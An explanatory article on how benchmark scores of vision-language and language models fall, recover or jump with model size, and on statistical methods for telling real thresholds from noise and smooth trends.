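On CountBench, a test of counting objects in pictures, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists scores of 88.4 for the 2B model, 84.9 for the 4B, 80.5 for the 8B and 94.9 for the 32B. Someone who compared only the 8B and 32B models would see a 14-point jump and might call counting emergent, even though the 2B model outscored the 8B. Researchers call it inverse scaling when a larger model scores lower than a smaller one from the same family, and a U-shaped curve when the score later recovers.

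Falling scores matter because a later recovery can look like a new ability. They can also be a sign of noise. If a model family's scores go up and down by chance, some of the rises will be large enough to be mistaken for real jumps in capability.

Many falls are temporary or depend on something other than size. The counting scores above are for the standard Qwen3-VL models. The versions trained to reason at length before answering score 84.1, 89.4, 91.5 and 94.1 at the same sizes, with no fall. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a competition that collected language tasks on which larger models did worse. Zhao and colleagues report that when other researchers tested even larger models, scores on most of the winning tasks fell and then rose again as model size increased.

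### Questions with "not" in them

The best-known claim of a U-shape in VLMs concerns negation. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to insert a "not" into questions from 20 existing visual datasets, so that "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?" The two options were the original right answer and one wrong answer, and the wrong answer was now the correct choice. GPT-4o could negate 7,379 of the 9,018 questions, and 97 of the 100 checked by hand were correct. Guessing gets 50%, and people scored 89% on a sample of 100.

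Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models from seven families on the original and negated versions of the questions. They call Qwen2-VL-72B the best model. It scored 92.2% on the originals and 72.7% on the negated questions, although their table shows Molmo-72B slightly higher on the negated ones, at 74.5%. On average, the models scored 29.7 points lower on the negated questions. Several scored well below 50% on them, as they would if they often ignored the "not".

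The paper describes the effect of size as a "hint" of a U-shape, which is about right given the mixed results. The three Cambrian models follow a U, scoring 55.7% at 8B, 50.3% at 13B and 59.9% at 34B. VILA, the other family the paper names, rises, falls and rises again, scoring 39.6%, 56.7%, 51.4% and 73.2% on general questions at 3B, 8B, 13B and 40B. LLaVA-1.5 has only two sizes, and the larger one scores lower. Scores in the other four families rise throughout.

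Cambrian's 5.4-point fall is over six standard errors on a test of more than 7,000 questions, so sampling noise can't explain it. But the Cambrian models differ in more than size, because their backbones come from different families. Two versions of Molmo, both labelled 7B, score 38.6% and 55.3%, a gap about three times as large as Cambrian's fall.

### Two improving skills, one falling score

Zhang and colleagues explain the U-shape by two skills that develop at different rates, answering the plain question and understanding the negation. Suppose a model would answer the plain question correctly with probability a, and handles the negation with probability b, independently. With two options, it can get the negated question right in two ways. It can succeed at both skills, or it can fail at both, because two mistakes cancel out:

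score = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A small model with a = 0.6 and b = 0.1 scores 42%. A medium one with 0.9 and 0.2 scores 26%, and a large one with 0.95 and 0.8 scores 77%. Both skills improve at each step, yet the score falls by 16 points and then rises by 51. Rearranging the formula shows why:

score − 0.5 = 2(a − 0.5)(b − 0.5)

While b is below 0.5, a model that knows more about the plain question gets the negated one wrong more reliably.

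In this example, b rises steeply between the last two models, but the curve can turn without any abrupt change. In the next example, both skills improve by equal steps:

| Model | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 46% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.3 | 44% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 64% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 86% |

The first three models score near chance and the last two score well above it. This fits the 2022 definition of emergence, although neither skill has a threshold.

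An earlier study of language models measured the two skills separately. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, tested models on 100 negated questions without images. To estimate b, they measured how well each model could tell a negated question from a plain one, and rescaled the result so that guessing counts as zero. Putting their measurements for five models from OpenAI's GPT-3 Text Series into the formula gives the following comparison:

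| Model | Plain questions | Score from the formula | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage | 47% | 53% | 53% |
| curie | 51% | 49% | 48% |
| davinci | 88% | 14% | 31% |
| davinci-v2 | 94% | 85% | 56% |
| davinci-v3 | 95% | 93% | 71% |

The formula puts the turn in the right place but exaggerates both the fall and the recovery, by far more than noise from using only 100 questions could explain. The researchers say they want to explain the shape of such curves, not predict exact scores. The last two models are also later versions of davinci, so the recovery may come from better training rather than size.

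In the same study, a different prompt was enough to change the shape of the curve. With a plain prompt, four GPT-3 models scored 54%, 54%, 36% and 33% from smallest to largest. With a prompt containing examples of worked reasoning, they scored 48%, 48%, 53% and 65%. The curve only falls if all the models in a family lack the negation skill, only rises if they all have it, and forms a U if the skill develops partway through the family's range. In an experiment with GPT-2, raising the share of negated training sentences from 0.01% to 0.1% and then 1% turned a falling curve into a U and then into a rising one. Negation is also rare in the training data of VLMs. According to *NegVQA*, only 1.1% of the conversations used to fine-tune LLaVA contain the word "not".

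Solving the formula for b gives a rough check of whether this account fits the VLMs:

b = (score + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

| Model | Plain questions | Negated questions | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian 8B | 83.8% | 55.7% | 0.58 |
| Cambrian 13B | 83.6% | 50.3% | 0.50 |
| Cambrian 34B | 87.4% | 59.9% | 0.63 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 73.3% | 47.9% | 0.45 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 74.3% | 40.3% | 0.30 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 85.4% | 53.4% | 0.55 |
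| Qwen2-VL 7B | 88.8% | 57.2% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 92.2% | 72.7% | 0.77 |

This explanation works only if *a*, the accuracy on plain questions, rises where the score falls. But *a* hardly changes between the two smaller Cambrian models, or between the two LLaVA-1.5 models. Under the formula, the score can then fall only if the larger model handles negation worse. The formula doesn't fit InstructBLIP 7B at all. The model gets 55.3% on the plain questions, so it should get at least 44.7% on the negated ones, but it gets 28.9%, perhaps because some of its answers were unreadable. Two improving skills can produce a U-shaped curve, but they don't seem to have caused the falls in *NegVQA*.

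### Falls inside a flat total

A total score can stay flat because larger models do worse on some questions and better on others. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for this in 56 language models on six multiple-choice tasks. They grouped the questions by difficulty and plotted performance on each group against training computation. Performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. At first the two trends roughly cancelled out. The total rose sharply only when both groups were improving, which looked like emergence.

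One of the hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of 0.18 to the correct option and 0.29 to the option that would be correct without the "doesn't".

The sorting method probably creates part of the pattern. Wu and Lo define a question's difficulty by how badly models below the apparent threshold did on it. The weakest of these models are close to guessing on every question, so the questions with the worst average scores will tend to be those on which slightly better models did worse than guessing. A fairer test would sort the questions with one set of models and plot the results of another. Wu and Lo also used the difficulty groups to forecast the later rise, and their forecasts were better than those of a standard S-shaped curve on three tasks, but they chose the type of curve for each group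 after seeing the shapes.

### 375 cases in four VLM families

The most thorough search for scores that fall as VLMs grow is the October 2026 study by Saxena and colleagues. It tested six sizes of Qwen3-VL, eight of InternVL3.5, three of Gemma 3 and two of Molmo 2, for a total of 19 models. Each model answered 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks, whose developers had already divided the questions into subtasks such as organic chemistry or jigsaw puzzles. The study compared every pair of sizes within a family on every subtask with at least 20 questions, for a total of 10,434 comparisons.

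For each one, it counts the questions that only one of the two models got right:

lead of the smaller model = questions only the smaller got right − questions only the larger got right

We count a result as inverse scaling when the smaller model answers at least five more questions correctly than the larger one. The largest gap is on BLINK's Jigsaw subtask, where the model must choose which of two pieces completes a picture. Qwen3-VL 4B scored 84.0% on the 150 questions, while the 30B-A3B model scored 60.0%. Only the 4B model was right on 45 questions and only the 30B-A3B was right on 9, which gives the smaller model a lead of 36.

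The study found 375 cases, or 3.6% of the comparisons. BLINK had the highest rate, at 14.4%, compared with 2.3% for MMMU. The larger model was ahead in about three quarters of all comparisons, and in 5,000 of them it led by at least five questions.

Most falls span only part of the size range. When the smallest and largest models of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 are compared, the smallest leads by five points or more in only 9 of 666 comparisons. In 87% of the family and subtask combinations that contain a fall, scores go up and down with size instead of falling steadily. A researcher who compared only two sizes on one of these curves could report a fall or a jump, depending on which two they chose.

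### How many of the falls are real?

A lead of five questions is a low threshold, because if two equally good models disagree on 26 questions, the smaller one will lead by at least five about one time in six. In nearly half the cases (183 of 375), the lead is only five to seven questions. When Saxena and colleagues reran six of the strongest cases on different hardware, with nothing else changed, the leads moved by up to 11 questions. Even the order of two models can depend on who runs the test. On BLINK, Qwen's developers report 69.1 for the 8B and 67.3 for the 32B, while the scores in this study are 65.9 and 66.7.

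On McNemar's test, 133 of the 375 cases have a p-value below 0.05 before any correction. That count means little by itself, because the researchers picked the cases from the same data they tested. If size made no difference to any score, chance could put up to about 520 of the 10,434 comparisons below 0.05. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction over the 375 cases, 54 remain significant, but this correction ignores how the researchers selected them. Correcting over all 10,434 comparisons leaves 16 significant. The same procedure finds 2,478 comparisons in which the larger model scores significantly higher.

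The 16 cases are the most trustworthy, but they are not all independent. At least four compare the same weak result, InternVL3.5 30B-A3B's score on BLINK's Forensic Detection subtask, with different smaller models.

The study used both MMMU's small public sets and its large test set, so results from the small sets can be checked against the test set. The small sets have 29 questions on the mechanics of materials. From 1B to 241B, the InternVL3.5 models scored 27.6%, 48.3%, 44.8%, 31.0%, 51.7%, 58.6%, 62.1% and 27.6% on them. These scores include a 21-point jump between the two smallest models, a 34-point fall between the two largest, and six of the 375 cases. The test set has 364 questions on the same subject, and the family has no cases there. Only one of the ten cases from the small sets recurs in the test set. InternVL3.5 14B still trails the 8B on music, but by 3.3 points instead of 22.9.

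Models in a family can also differ in more than size. In 104 cases the two models have vision encoders of different sizes, and in InternVL3.5 the larger encoder is nearly twenty times the size of the smaller. Many of the losing models are mixtures of experts, and excluding them leaves 193 cases. Gemma 3 is a cleaner comparison because all three sizes share one frozen encoder and none is a mixture of experts. It still shows 26 cases in 666 comparisons, about the same rate as the study overall. In one, the 4B model beats the 27B by 39 points on 71 questions about basic economics. The training data may still differ between sizes, and larger models may have seen more of the test questions.

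The best evidence that some falls are real is that 13 subtasks show them in at least three of the four families. If each family's affected subtasks were scattered at random among the 222 in the study, only about four would recur this often. Ten of the 13 remain when the comparison is limited to models with the same class of encoder, and eight when it excludes mixture-of-experts models. But all the families answered the same questions, and a subtask on which models' answers differ a lot can more easily produce a five-question lead in every family.

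The smaller models also kept their leads in all six BLINK cases when the researchers reran them with the answer options reordered, although Qwen3-VL 4B's lead over the 32B model on Jigsaw shrank from 30 questions to 9.

The accuracies in these reruns show that the six cases are of two kinds. On Jigsaw, the 4B models of Qwen3-VL and Molmo 2 score about 80%, and their larger relatives score between 59% and 64%. The smaller models clearly have a skill that is weaker in the larger ones. The other kind appears in Multi-view Reasoning, the only subtask with falls in all four families, where the task is to tell whether a camera moved left or right. Qwen3-VL 2B and 8B both score 51.9%, about what guessing would get, and the 32B scores 24.1%.

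A model that couldn't detect movement would score about 50%, so the 32B probably detects it but names the wrong direction. Reversing all its answers would raise its score to 76%. It may be confusing camera movement with the movement of objects in view, an error similar to overlooking a "not". In the main results, the 235B model scores about 12 points higher than the 32B but still lower than the 2B.

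Unreadable answers could explain some of the other falls. On Forensic Detection, which asks which of four images is a real photograph, InternVL3.5 2B scores 23.5%, about the same as guessing, while the 30B-A3B scores only 2.3% (3 of 132). Saxena and colleagues had GPT-5.4 examine 1,300 questions that the smaller model got right and the larger one got wrong, and it attributed none of the errors to answer format. Three of the researchers checked 127 of these and judged 84% to be genuine errors, with the rest ambiguous or wrongly labelled. But they had removed empty answers and single characters other than letters before drawing the sample, so such answers could still have caused part of the fall.

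### Does step-by-step reasoning remove the falls?

The researchers also reran both models in all 375 cases with an instruction to think step by step. The smaller model's median lead fell from eight questions to zero. The smaller model still led by at least five questions in 96 cases, but the larger model now led by at least five in 101. The change was partly due to the smaller models, which became less accurate in 251 cases.

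The effect depended on the benchmark. Only 8 of 105 cases remained on MMMU's test set, where many questions require knowledge and calculation, compared with 40 of 95 on BLINK. Step-by-step reasoning may help a larger model use what it has recognised in an image, but help less if the model has misread the image.

The researchers selected these leads for being large under the old prompt, so some would probably have shrunk under any new one. Rerunning the cases with only the wording of the original instruction changed would show how much of the drop comes from the reasoning.

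Neither prompt can show whether a fall comes from luck in training, as it did in the counting experiment by Zhao and colleagues. Average accuracy there fell and then rose with model width because the share of successful training runs changed, while the successful runs kept improving.

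## How can a threshold be told apart from a smooth curve?

When the sizes in a model family are far apart, a sudden step and a gradual rise can both fit the same scores, differing only at sizes nobody has tested. Testing more sizes therefore helps more than any statistical method. With enough sizes, researchers can fit several curves and check which best predicts the score of a model left out of the fit. But most such fits use average scores, which can rise smoothly even when individual skills appear abruptly.

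### Why three sizes aren't enough

The LLaVA-OneVision models score 26.8%, 60.1% and 62.0% on EgoSchema. A step from 26.8% to about 61%, placed anywhere between 0.5B and 7.6B parameters, fits all three scores to within one percentage point.

A smooth S-shaped curve fits even better. With N for the backbone size in billions, this one starts from the chance level of 20% and levels off at 62%:

score = 20 + 42 / (1 + exp(−4(log₁₀N − 0.11)))

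The curve gives 26.8%, 60.2% and 62.0% at the three sizes. Its rise is gradual, as model size has to increase 12.5-fold to take it from a tenth to nine tenths of its total rise.

Each curve has three adjustable parameters and is fitted to three scores, so a close fit is no evidence for either. At 2B, however, the S-curve predicts 49%, while the step predicts either 27% or 61%. A score of about 49% from a 2B model would be strong evidence against the step. A score near 27% or 61% would be harder to interpret, because it could reflect a step, a steeper S-curve or an unusual training run.

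### What a fourth size adds

Qwen2.5-VL comes in four sizes. *BMMR* (Xi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 20,458 college-level questions in English and Chinese, with and without written reasoning before the answer. *M³-VQA* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on about 13,000 questions that require combining facts about several people, places or things. The last three columns show the gain in points per tenfold increase in size.

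| Test | 3B | 7B | 32B | 72B | 3B to 7B | 7B to 32B | 32B to 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMMR, with reasoning | 13.57 | 26.07 | 34.09 | 38.22 | 34 | 12 | 12 |
| BMMR, without reasoning | 15.47 | 22.38 | 33.84 | 29.71 | 19 | 17 | −12 |
| M³-VQA | 18.7 | 22.5 | 28.7 | 32.6 | 10 | 9 | 11 |

In the first row, scores rise almost three times as fast below 7B as above it. Without the 7B model, the rates would be 20 and 12, which would look like a gentle bend. Including 7B as a fourth size shows that the steep part is between 3B and 7B, and that scores then keep rising at a steady rate instead of levelling off. Sampling noise can't explain the bend, because with this many questions the standard error of the first rate is only about one point.

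Four model sizes still can't show whether scores were flat below 3B, as the 2022 definition of emergence requires. Scores might have been flat up to 3B, or they might already have been rising well before it.

The second row suggests that much of the bend comes from the prompt. Writing out the reasoning lowers the 3B model's score by 1.9 points and raises the 7B model's by 3.7, which accounts for 5.6 of the 12.5 points between them. On M³-VQA, the same four models follow almost a straight line, so the 7B model isn't generally better than expected for its size.

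M³-VQA also has a more striking candidate for a threshold. The InternVL2.5 models score 18.8, 18.7, 16.5, 28.6 and 31.3 at 4B, 8B, 26B, 38B and 78B. Scores are flat or falling across the first three sizes, then jump by 12.1 points between 26B and 38B, a rate of 73 points per tenfold increase in model size. But the 8B and 26B models have InternLM2.5 backbones, while the other three have Qwen2.5 backbones. The Qwen2.5-based models alone gain about 10 points per tenfold increase from 4B to 38B and 9 from 38B to 78B, with no sign of a jump. Testing more sizes therefore helps identify a threshold only if the models have backbones from the same series.

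### Fitting and comparing curves

Five simple curves cover most of the shapes that people have in mind when they argue about emergence:

| Curve | Formula | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | score = a + b·log₁₀N | 2 |
| Power law with a floor | error = e + A/N^α | 3 |
| Logistic | score = h / (1 + exp(−k(log₁₀N − m))) | 3 |
| Step | score = l if N < s, otherwise h | 3 |
| Broken line | score = a + b·log₁₀N, with a different slope above size s | 4 |

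In the power law, the floor e is the error that would remain however large the model became. In the logistic curve, h is the highest score, m sets the midpoint and k sets the steepness. The logistic curve approaches a step as k increases, so a smooth curve and a step differ only in degree.

A curve with more adjustable numbers can follow the data more closely whether or not it is right. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for each one. With n scores, k adjustable numbers and SSE for the sum of the squared errors,

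BIC = n·ln(SSE/n) + k·ln(n)

and lower is better. A second way to compare curves is to fit them without one of the models and see how well they predict its score. The table does both for Qwen2.5-VL on BMMR with reasoning.

| Curve | SSE | BIC | Score predicted for 72B (actual 38.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | 22.2 | 9.6 | 42.0 |
| Power law with a floor | 2.2 | 1.7 | 35.5 |
| Logistic | 4.9 | 5.0 | 34.6 |
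| Step | 76.3 | 16.0 | 30.1 |
| Broken line | 0.006 | −20.4 | Depends on where the break is |

The broken line's large apparent advantage on BIC is meaningless because the line has four adjustable numbers for only four scores, and BIC is meant for cases with many more data points. The break could also be anywhere between 3B and 7B without changing the fit.

Of the remaining curves, the power law fits best. It misses the 32B score by 1.1 points, more than three times the sampling error, but differences between training runs could be that large. The straight line explains 94% of the variation (R² = 0.94) even though it misses by up to 3.6 points, so a high R² is poor evidence that a trend is straight.

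None of the first four curves predicts the 72B score to within 2.5 points. A broken line with its break at 7B would predict 38.4, which is almost exactly right, but we chose that break after seeing the scores. A fair test would set the break before the next model came out.

Leaving out a size in the middle is a more useful way to tell a step from a smooth curve, because their predictions differ most there. A power law fitted to the other three sizes predicts 22.8% for the 7B model, while a step predicts either 13.6% or about 36%. The actual score of 26.1% is 3 points from the power law's prediction and at least 10 from either step prediction. The total score therefore almost certainly doesn't rise in a single step, although some of the skills it measures might.

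With more sizes, a single formula can cover both smooth and sharp changes. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join power laws together at one or more breaks. With x for whatever is growing, such as model size or training data, and one break, the error is

error = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here a is the floor and b sets the overall level. The error falls with exponent c₀ well before the break at d and with exponent c₀ + c₁ well after it. The width of the break depends on f, and a small f makes it sharp. Researchers can estimate f and report its uncertainty instead of choosing between a threshold and a smooth curve.

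This formula made the most accurate predictions for 69% of a set of image classification tasks, where x was the amount of training data. The next best of the four alternatives was most accurate for 14%. But Caballero and colleagues usually fitted the formula to data that already included the area around a break. With one break, it also has six adjustable numbers, so fitting it requires at least seven model sizes, and few VLM families have that many.

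The formula also shows why a sharp threshold is hard to predict from smaller models. Suppose c₁ is 1 and the largest model tested is half the size at which the break occurs. If the break is gradual (f = 1), the last factor has already lowered the part of the error above the floor by a third, which is a clear sign of the coming break. The reduction is only 0.01% if the break is sharp (f = 0.1), too small for any realistic benchmark to detect.

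### Breakthroughness and linearity

BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, describes the shape of a curve with two measures. Both use the range, which is the highest score in the model family minus the lowest. The range is negative if the highest score comes from a smaller model than the lowest score does. A "step" is the change in score from one model size to the next.

breakthroughness = range / √(median of the squared steps)

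linearity = range / √(mean of the squared steps)

If all the steps are equal, both measures equal the number of steps. One very large step among small ones raises the mean square much more than the median, so linearity falls and breakthroughness rises. Zhao and colleagues used the two measures to find the most abrupt and the steadiest of their 250 seeds on the counting task. The table applies them to the scores above.

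| Family and test | Breakthroughness | Linearity | Value for equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, EgoSchema | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, BMMR with reasoning | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, M³-VQA | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3 |
| InternVL2.5, M³-VQA | 6.0 | 2.4 | 4 |

The InternVL2.5 jump stands out, as it should, but we can't tell from the scores whether a change of backbone caused it. Another limit is that three sizes, as in the first row, give only two steps. The median of two numbers equals their mean, so breakthroughness and linearity are always equal in this case.

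The middle rows are misleading because the formulas ignore the distances between sizes. Qwen2.5-VL has a higher breakthroughness on M³-VQA, where it follows almost a straight line, than on BMMR, where the line bends. The step from 7B to 32B is the widest of the three on a logarithmic scale, so a steady trend produces its largest rise there, which raises breakthroughness. Dividing each rise in score by the logarithm of the size ratio before applying the formulas would remove this problem.

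### One smooth law for 26 models

The largest attempt to fit a smooth curve to VLMs of different sizes is *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, from October 2026. Its Separable Law adds up three sources of error:

error = e + A/N^α + B/R^β

N is the size of the language backbone and R is the number of visual tokens. The second term shrinks as the backbone grows, the third shrinks as the model receives more visual tokens, and e is what remains. The law is called separable because neither term depends on the other's variable.

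The researchers tested 26 Qwen-VL and InternVL models on four benchmarks with high-resolution images, resized to between 224 and 4,096 pixels on the longer side. This gave 650 error rates, one for each combination of model, benchmark and image size. They fitted the law separately to each of five model series on each benchmark. Together, the 20 fits explain 89.8% of the variation (R²), and the residuals have a standard deviation of 4.1 points.

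BIC is much more useful with 650 data points than with four. A rival law that lets backbone size and visual tokens interact fits slightly better, which lowers the first term of its BIC by about 21. But it has 21 more parameters, which raises the penalty by 21 × ln(650), or 136. Its BIC is about 115 higher, so BIC favours the simpler law. The formula assumes independent data points, while these come from the same images and questions. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the images, the difference stayed between 94 and 123 in 95% of cases.

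However, none of the rival laws had a threshold in backbone size, so the comparison doesn't show that the effect of size is smooth. It shows only that adding the effects works better than multiplying them. A logistic version of the law, which keeps the error between 0 and 100%, predicts about as well as the original, so even this much data isn't enough to tell which smooth curve is right.

In three of the eight fits to Qwen-VL models, α reached its upper limit of 10. A term that falls that fast affects only the smallest model in the series, so the fitted curve looks like a step. But in each case the term adds only about one point of error to that model, so the steps are small.

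The researchers also tested predictions for backbone sizes left out of the fit. The typical error was 4.5 points for sizes in the middle of a series and 7.4 for the smallest and largest. This is accurate enough for many practical purposes. When they used the law to choose a model and image size within a computing budget, its choices averaged 0.76 points more error than the best option. But a jump of four points at one size would be indistinguishable from ordinary prediction error, and predicting results for a model larger than any tested is harder than predicting them for a size between those tested.

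### What a smooth average can hide

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and each has its own size threshold, below which models always fail and above which they always succeed. If the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1B and 100B parameters, the total score rises in a straight line, by 50 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, even though no question improves gradually. A good fit to an average can also hide an abrupt change in a single skill.

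*Not All Error Yields to Scale* therefore also follows single questions. It has 19,890 trajectories, each covering one question and all the models and image sizes in one series, and sorts them by average accuracy:

| Group | Average accuracy | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Above 90% | 20.0% |
| Responsive to scale | 20% to 90% | 49.4% |
| Persistently wrong | Below 20% | 30.7% |

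In the responsive group, the probability given to the correct option rises on average by 0.239 between the quarter of settings with the least computation and the quarter with the most. In the persistently wrong group, it rises by only 0.014, although it rises by more than 0.05 for 32% of these trajectories and falls by more than 0.05 for 28%.

The third group could also contain real thresholds. Each InternVL series has six sizes, so if only the largest model answers a question correctly, and does so at every image size, the average accuracy for that question is about 17%. The question would count as persistently wrong, even though this pattern is what people mean by emergence. The small average gain suggests that such cases are uncommon, but counting them would require a separate curve of accuracy against backbone size for each question.

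Grouping questions by topic also shows differences that don't appear in the total. For questions that require reasoning about a whole scene in aerial or satellite images, the fitted error floor is 78%. The average floor is about 23% both for aerial and satellite images overall and for scene reasoning overall. Most groups that involve reading text or identifying objects have a floor close to zero.

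*WOVEN* also fits smooth curves to averages. In its combined fit to four families, each family has its own starting level, but all share one slope for appearance and one for geometry. The slope for appearance is steeper by 28.7 points per tenfold increase in size, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 49.4. The combined fit gives good evidence that the two skills improve at different rates, but only a rough estimate of the difference.

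The straight-line fit provides hardly any evidence against a threshold, because it assumes there is no bend. Two of the four model families also have only two sizes each, too few to show one. A further check could test whether several families fall below the line just before the same size and above it just after. A shared threshold would produce that pattern, but random variation in single training runs usually wouldn't.

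### Looking below the apparent threshold

A small model's score of zero may conceal a low rate of success. Repeated sampling can reveal it. In this made-up example, three equally spaced sizes each answer 200 open-ended questions, first once and then 500 times:

| True success rate | Expected right answers, one try each | Expected right answers, 500 tries each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.04 | 20 |
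| 0.3% | 0.6 | 300 |
| 4% | 8 | 4,000 |

With one try per question, the two smaller models would probably both score about zero. With 500 tries, we can see that the success rate rises about 14-fold with each size. If that continued, the next size up would succeed a little over half the time. Someone with only the one-try scores would see roughly 0%, 0%, 4% and then more than 50%. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu et al., 2023) proposed using many samples per question to forecast emergent abilities in language models.

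The average success rate can also mislead. A rate of 0.02% over 200 questions could mean that the model occasionally solves each of them, or that it solves one of them 4% of the time and never solves the rest. Only the first would suggest that the model is beginning to acquire the whole skill. Repeated sampling is also of little use for multiple-choice questions, because lucky guesses outnumber rare real successes.

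Fine-tuning a small model on a task tests whether it could do the task with more training. Snell and colleagues (2024, cited by Zhao and colleagues) fine-tuned language models on tasks with emergent curves and found that the ability then appeared at smaller scales. This suggests that some small models have enough capacity but saw too few examples in ordinary training. Researchers can forecast the scale at which an ability will appear without fine-tuning by measuring how that scale shifts as they add fine-tuning examples, then extrapolating back to zero examples.

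*WOVEN* reports an example in a VLM, although its purpose was to improve the models rather than to forecast. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL 3B scores 26.4% on the main test, close to chance, and the 72B model scores 58.9%. After training on 22,728 examples, the 3B model scores 89.3%, and 88.2% on scenes of a kind it hadn't trained on, so its earlier failure didn't come from having too few parameters to pass the test.

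A model may still pass the test without having the full ability. When the researchers altered the starting scene but kept the action and question, the fine-tuned model scored only 38.3%, compared with 98% for people. If fine-tuning fails, the cause could be the wrong training examples rather than a lack of capacity. Scores on questions about which video frame comes just before or after another rose by about 30 points after training on the order of events, but by less than 5 after training on other kinds of question.

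A third approach is to plot scores against a model's loss on ordinary text instead of its size. Two models of the same size can differ in loss because one had more or better training, so loss may be a better guide to what they can do. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) plots BIG-Bench scores against perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. On six tasks with abrupt curves, accuracy rose sharply once perplexity fell below 8, a loss of about 2.1. On 12 other tasks, it rose gradually. At the same point, the 30B and 175B models began to separate correct from incorrect options more clearly, so the change was not limited to accuracy.

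The researchers chose the six tasks for their abrupt curves, which partly explains the contrast with the other 12. Du and colleagues also found jumps in 2024 when they plotted performance against training loss. If models of different sizes all improve at the same loss, size matters only because larger models usually reach a lower loss, and a smaller model with better training could cross the threshold too. Plotting against loss instead of size can explain why an ability appears at different sizes in different model families, but it doesn't make the ability's appearance gradual.

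### The order depends on the cut-off

A pass mark can also determine the order in which abilities seem to emerge. Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, shows why this can happen even when every curve is smooth. If the error on a task follows a power law with floor e, it falls to a chosen limit ε at size

N = (A / (ε − e))^(1/α)

Tasks can differ in all three of A, e and α. A task with a low A starts well, and one with a high α improves quickly, so the leader at a low pass mark needn't be the leader at a high one. Take two invented skills, both with no error floor. The first has A = 0.7 and α = 0.2, and the second has A = 0.9 and α = 0.35:

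| Skill | 3B | 7B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43.8% | 52.6% | 65.0% | 70.2% |
| Second | 38.7% | 54.5% | 73.2% | 79.9% |

Neither skill has a threshold, but with a pass mark of 40%, the first seems to emerge at 3B and the second at 7B. Raising the pass mark to 70% reverses the order, so that the second seems to emerge at 32B and the first at 72B.

Wang also reanalysed real scores on 29 small tasks from checkpoints of four language models. Some tasks combine others, such as taking the first letter of a word and capitalising it. Wang tested whether different models agree more on the learning order of a combined task and one of its parts than on the order of two unrelated simple tasks. With a pass mark of 30%, agreement was 25 points higher for the linked tasks. At 60%, the difference was 4 points. Under another definition of linked tasks, the difference changed sign between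 pass marks, although only five to seven linked pairs had usable results.

Models passed some tasks in an order that makes no sense as a sequence of learning. Excluding ties, they reached the pass mark on the simpler part before the combined task in only about a quarter of cases. At one checkpoint, a model scored 81% on taking a first letter and capitalising it but 7% on taking the first letter alone. Wang attributes such cases to the simple tasks' stricter answer formats. These results concern stages of training in text-only models, but an answer format that favours one task could distort a comparison of VLM sizes in the same way.

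*WOVEN* uses a single pass mark of 40% to order physical principles. The orders in three model families agree closely, with a Kendall's W of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, and *WOVEN* compares the sequence with the order in which infants come to understand the same principles. But Qwen2.5-VL 7B would pass both inertia and cohesion at a mark of 37% and neither at 42%. Repeating the ranking at several marks, using the scores for each principle, would show how much of the sequence depends on the choice of 40%.
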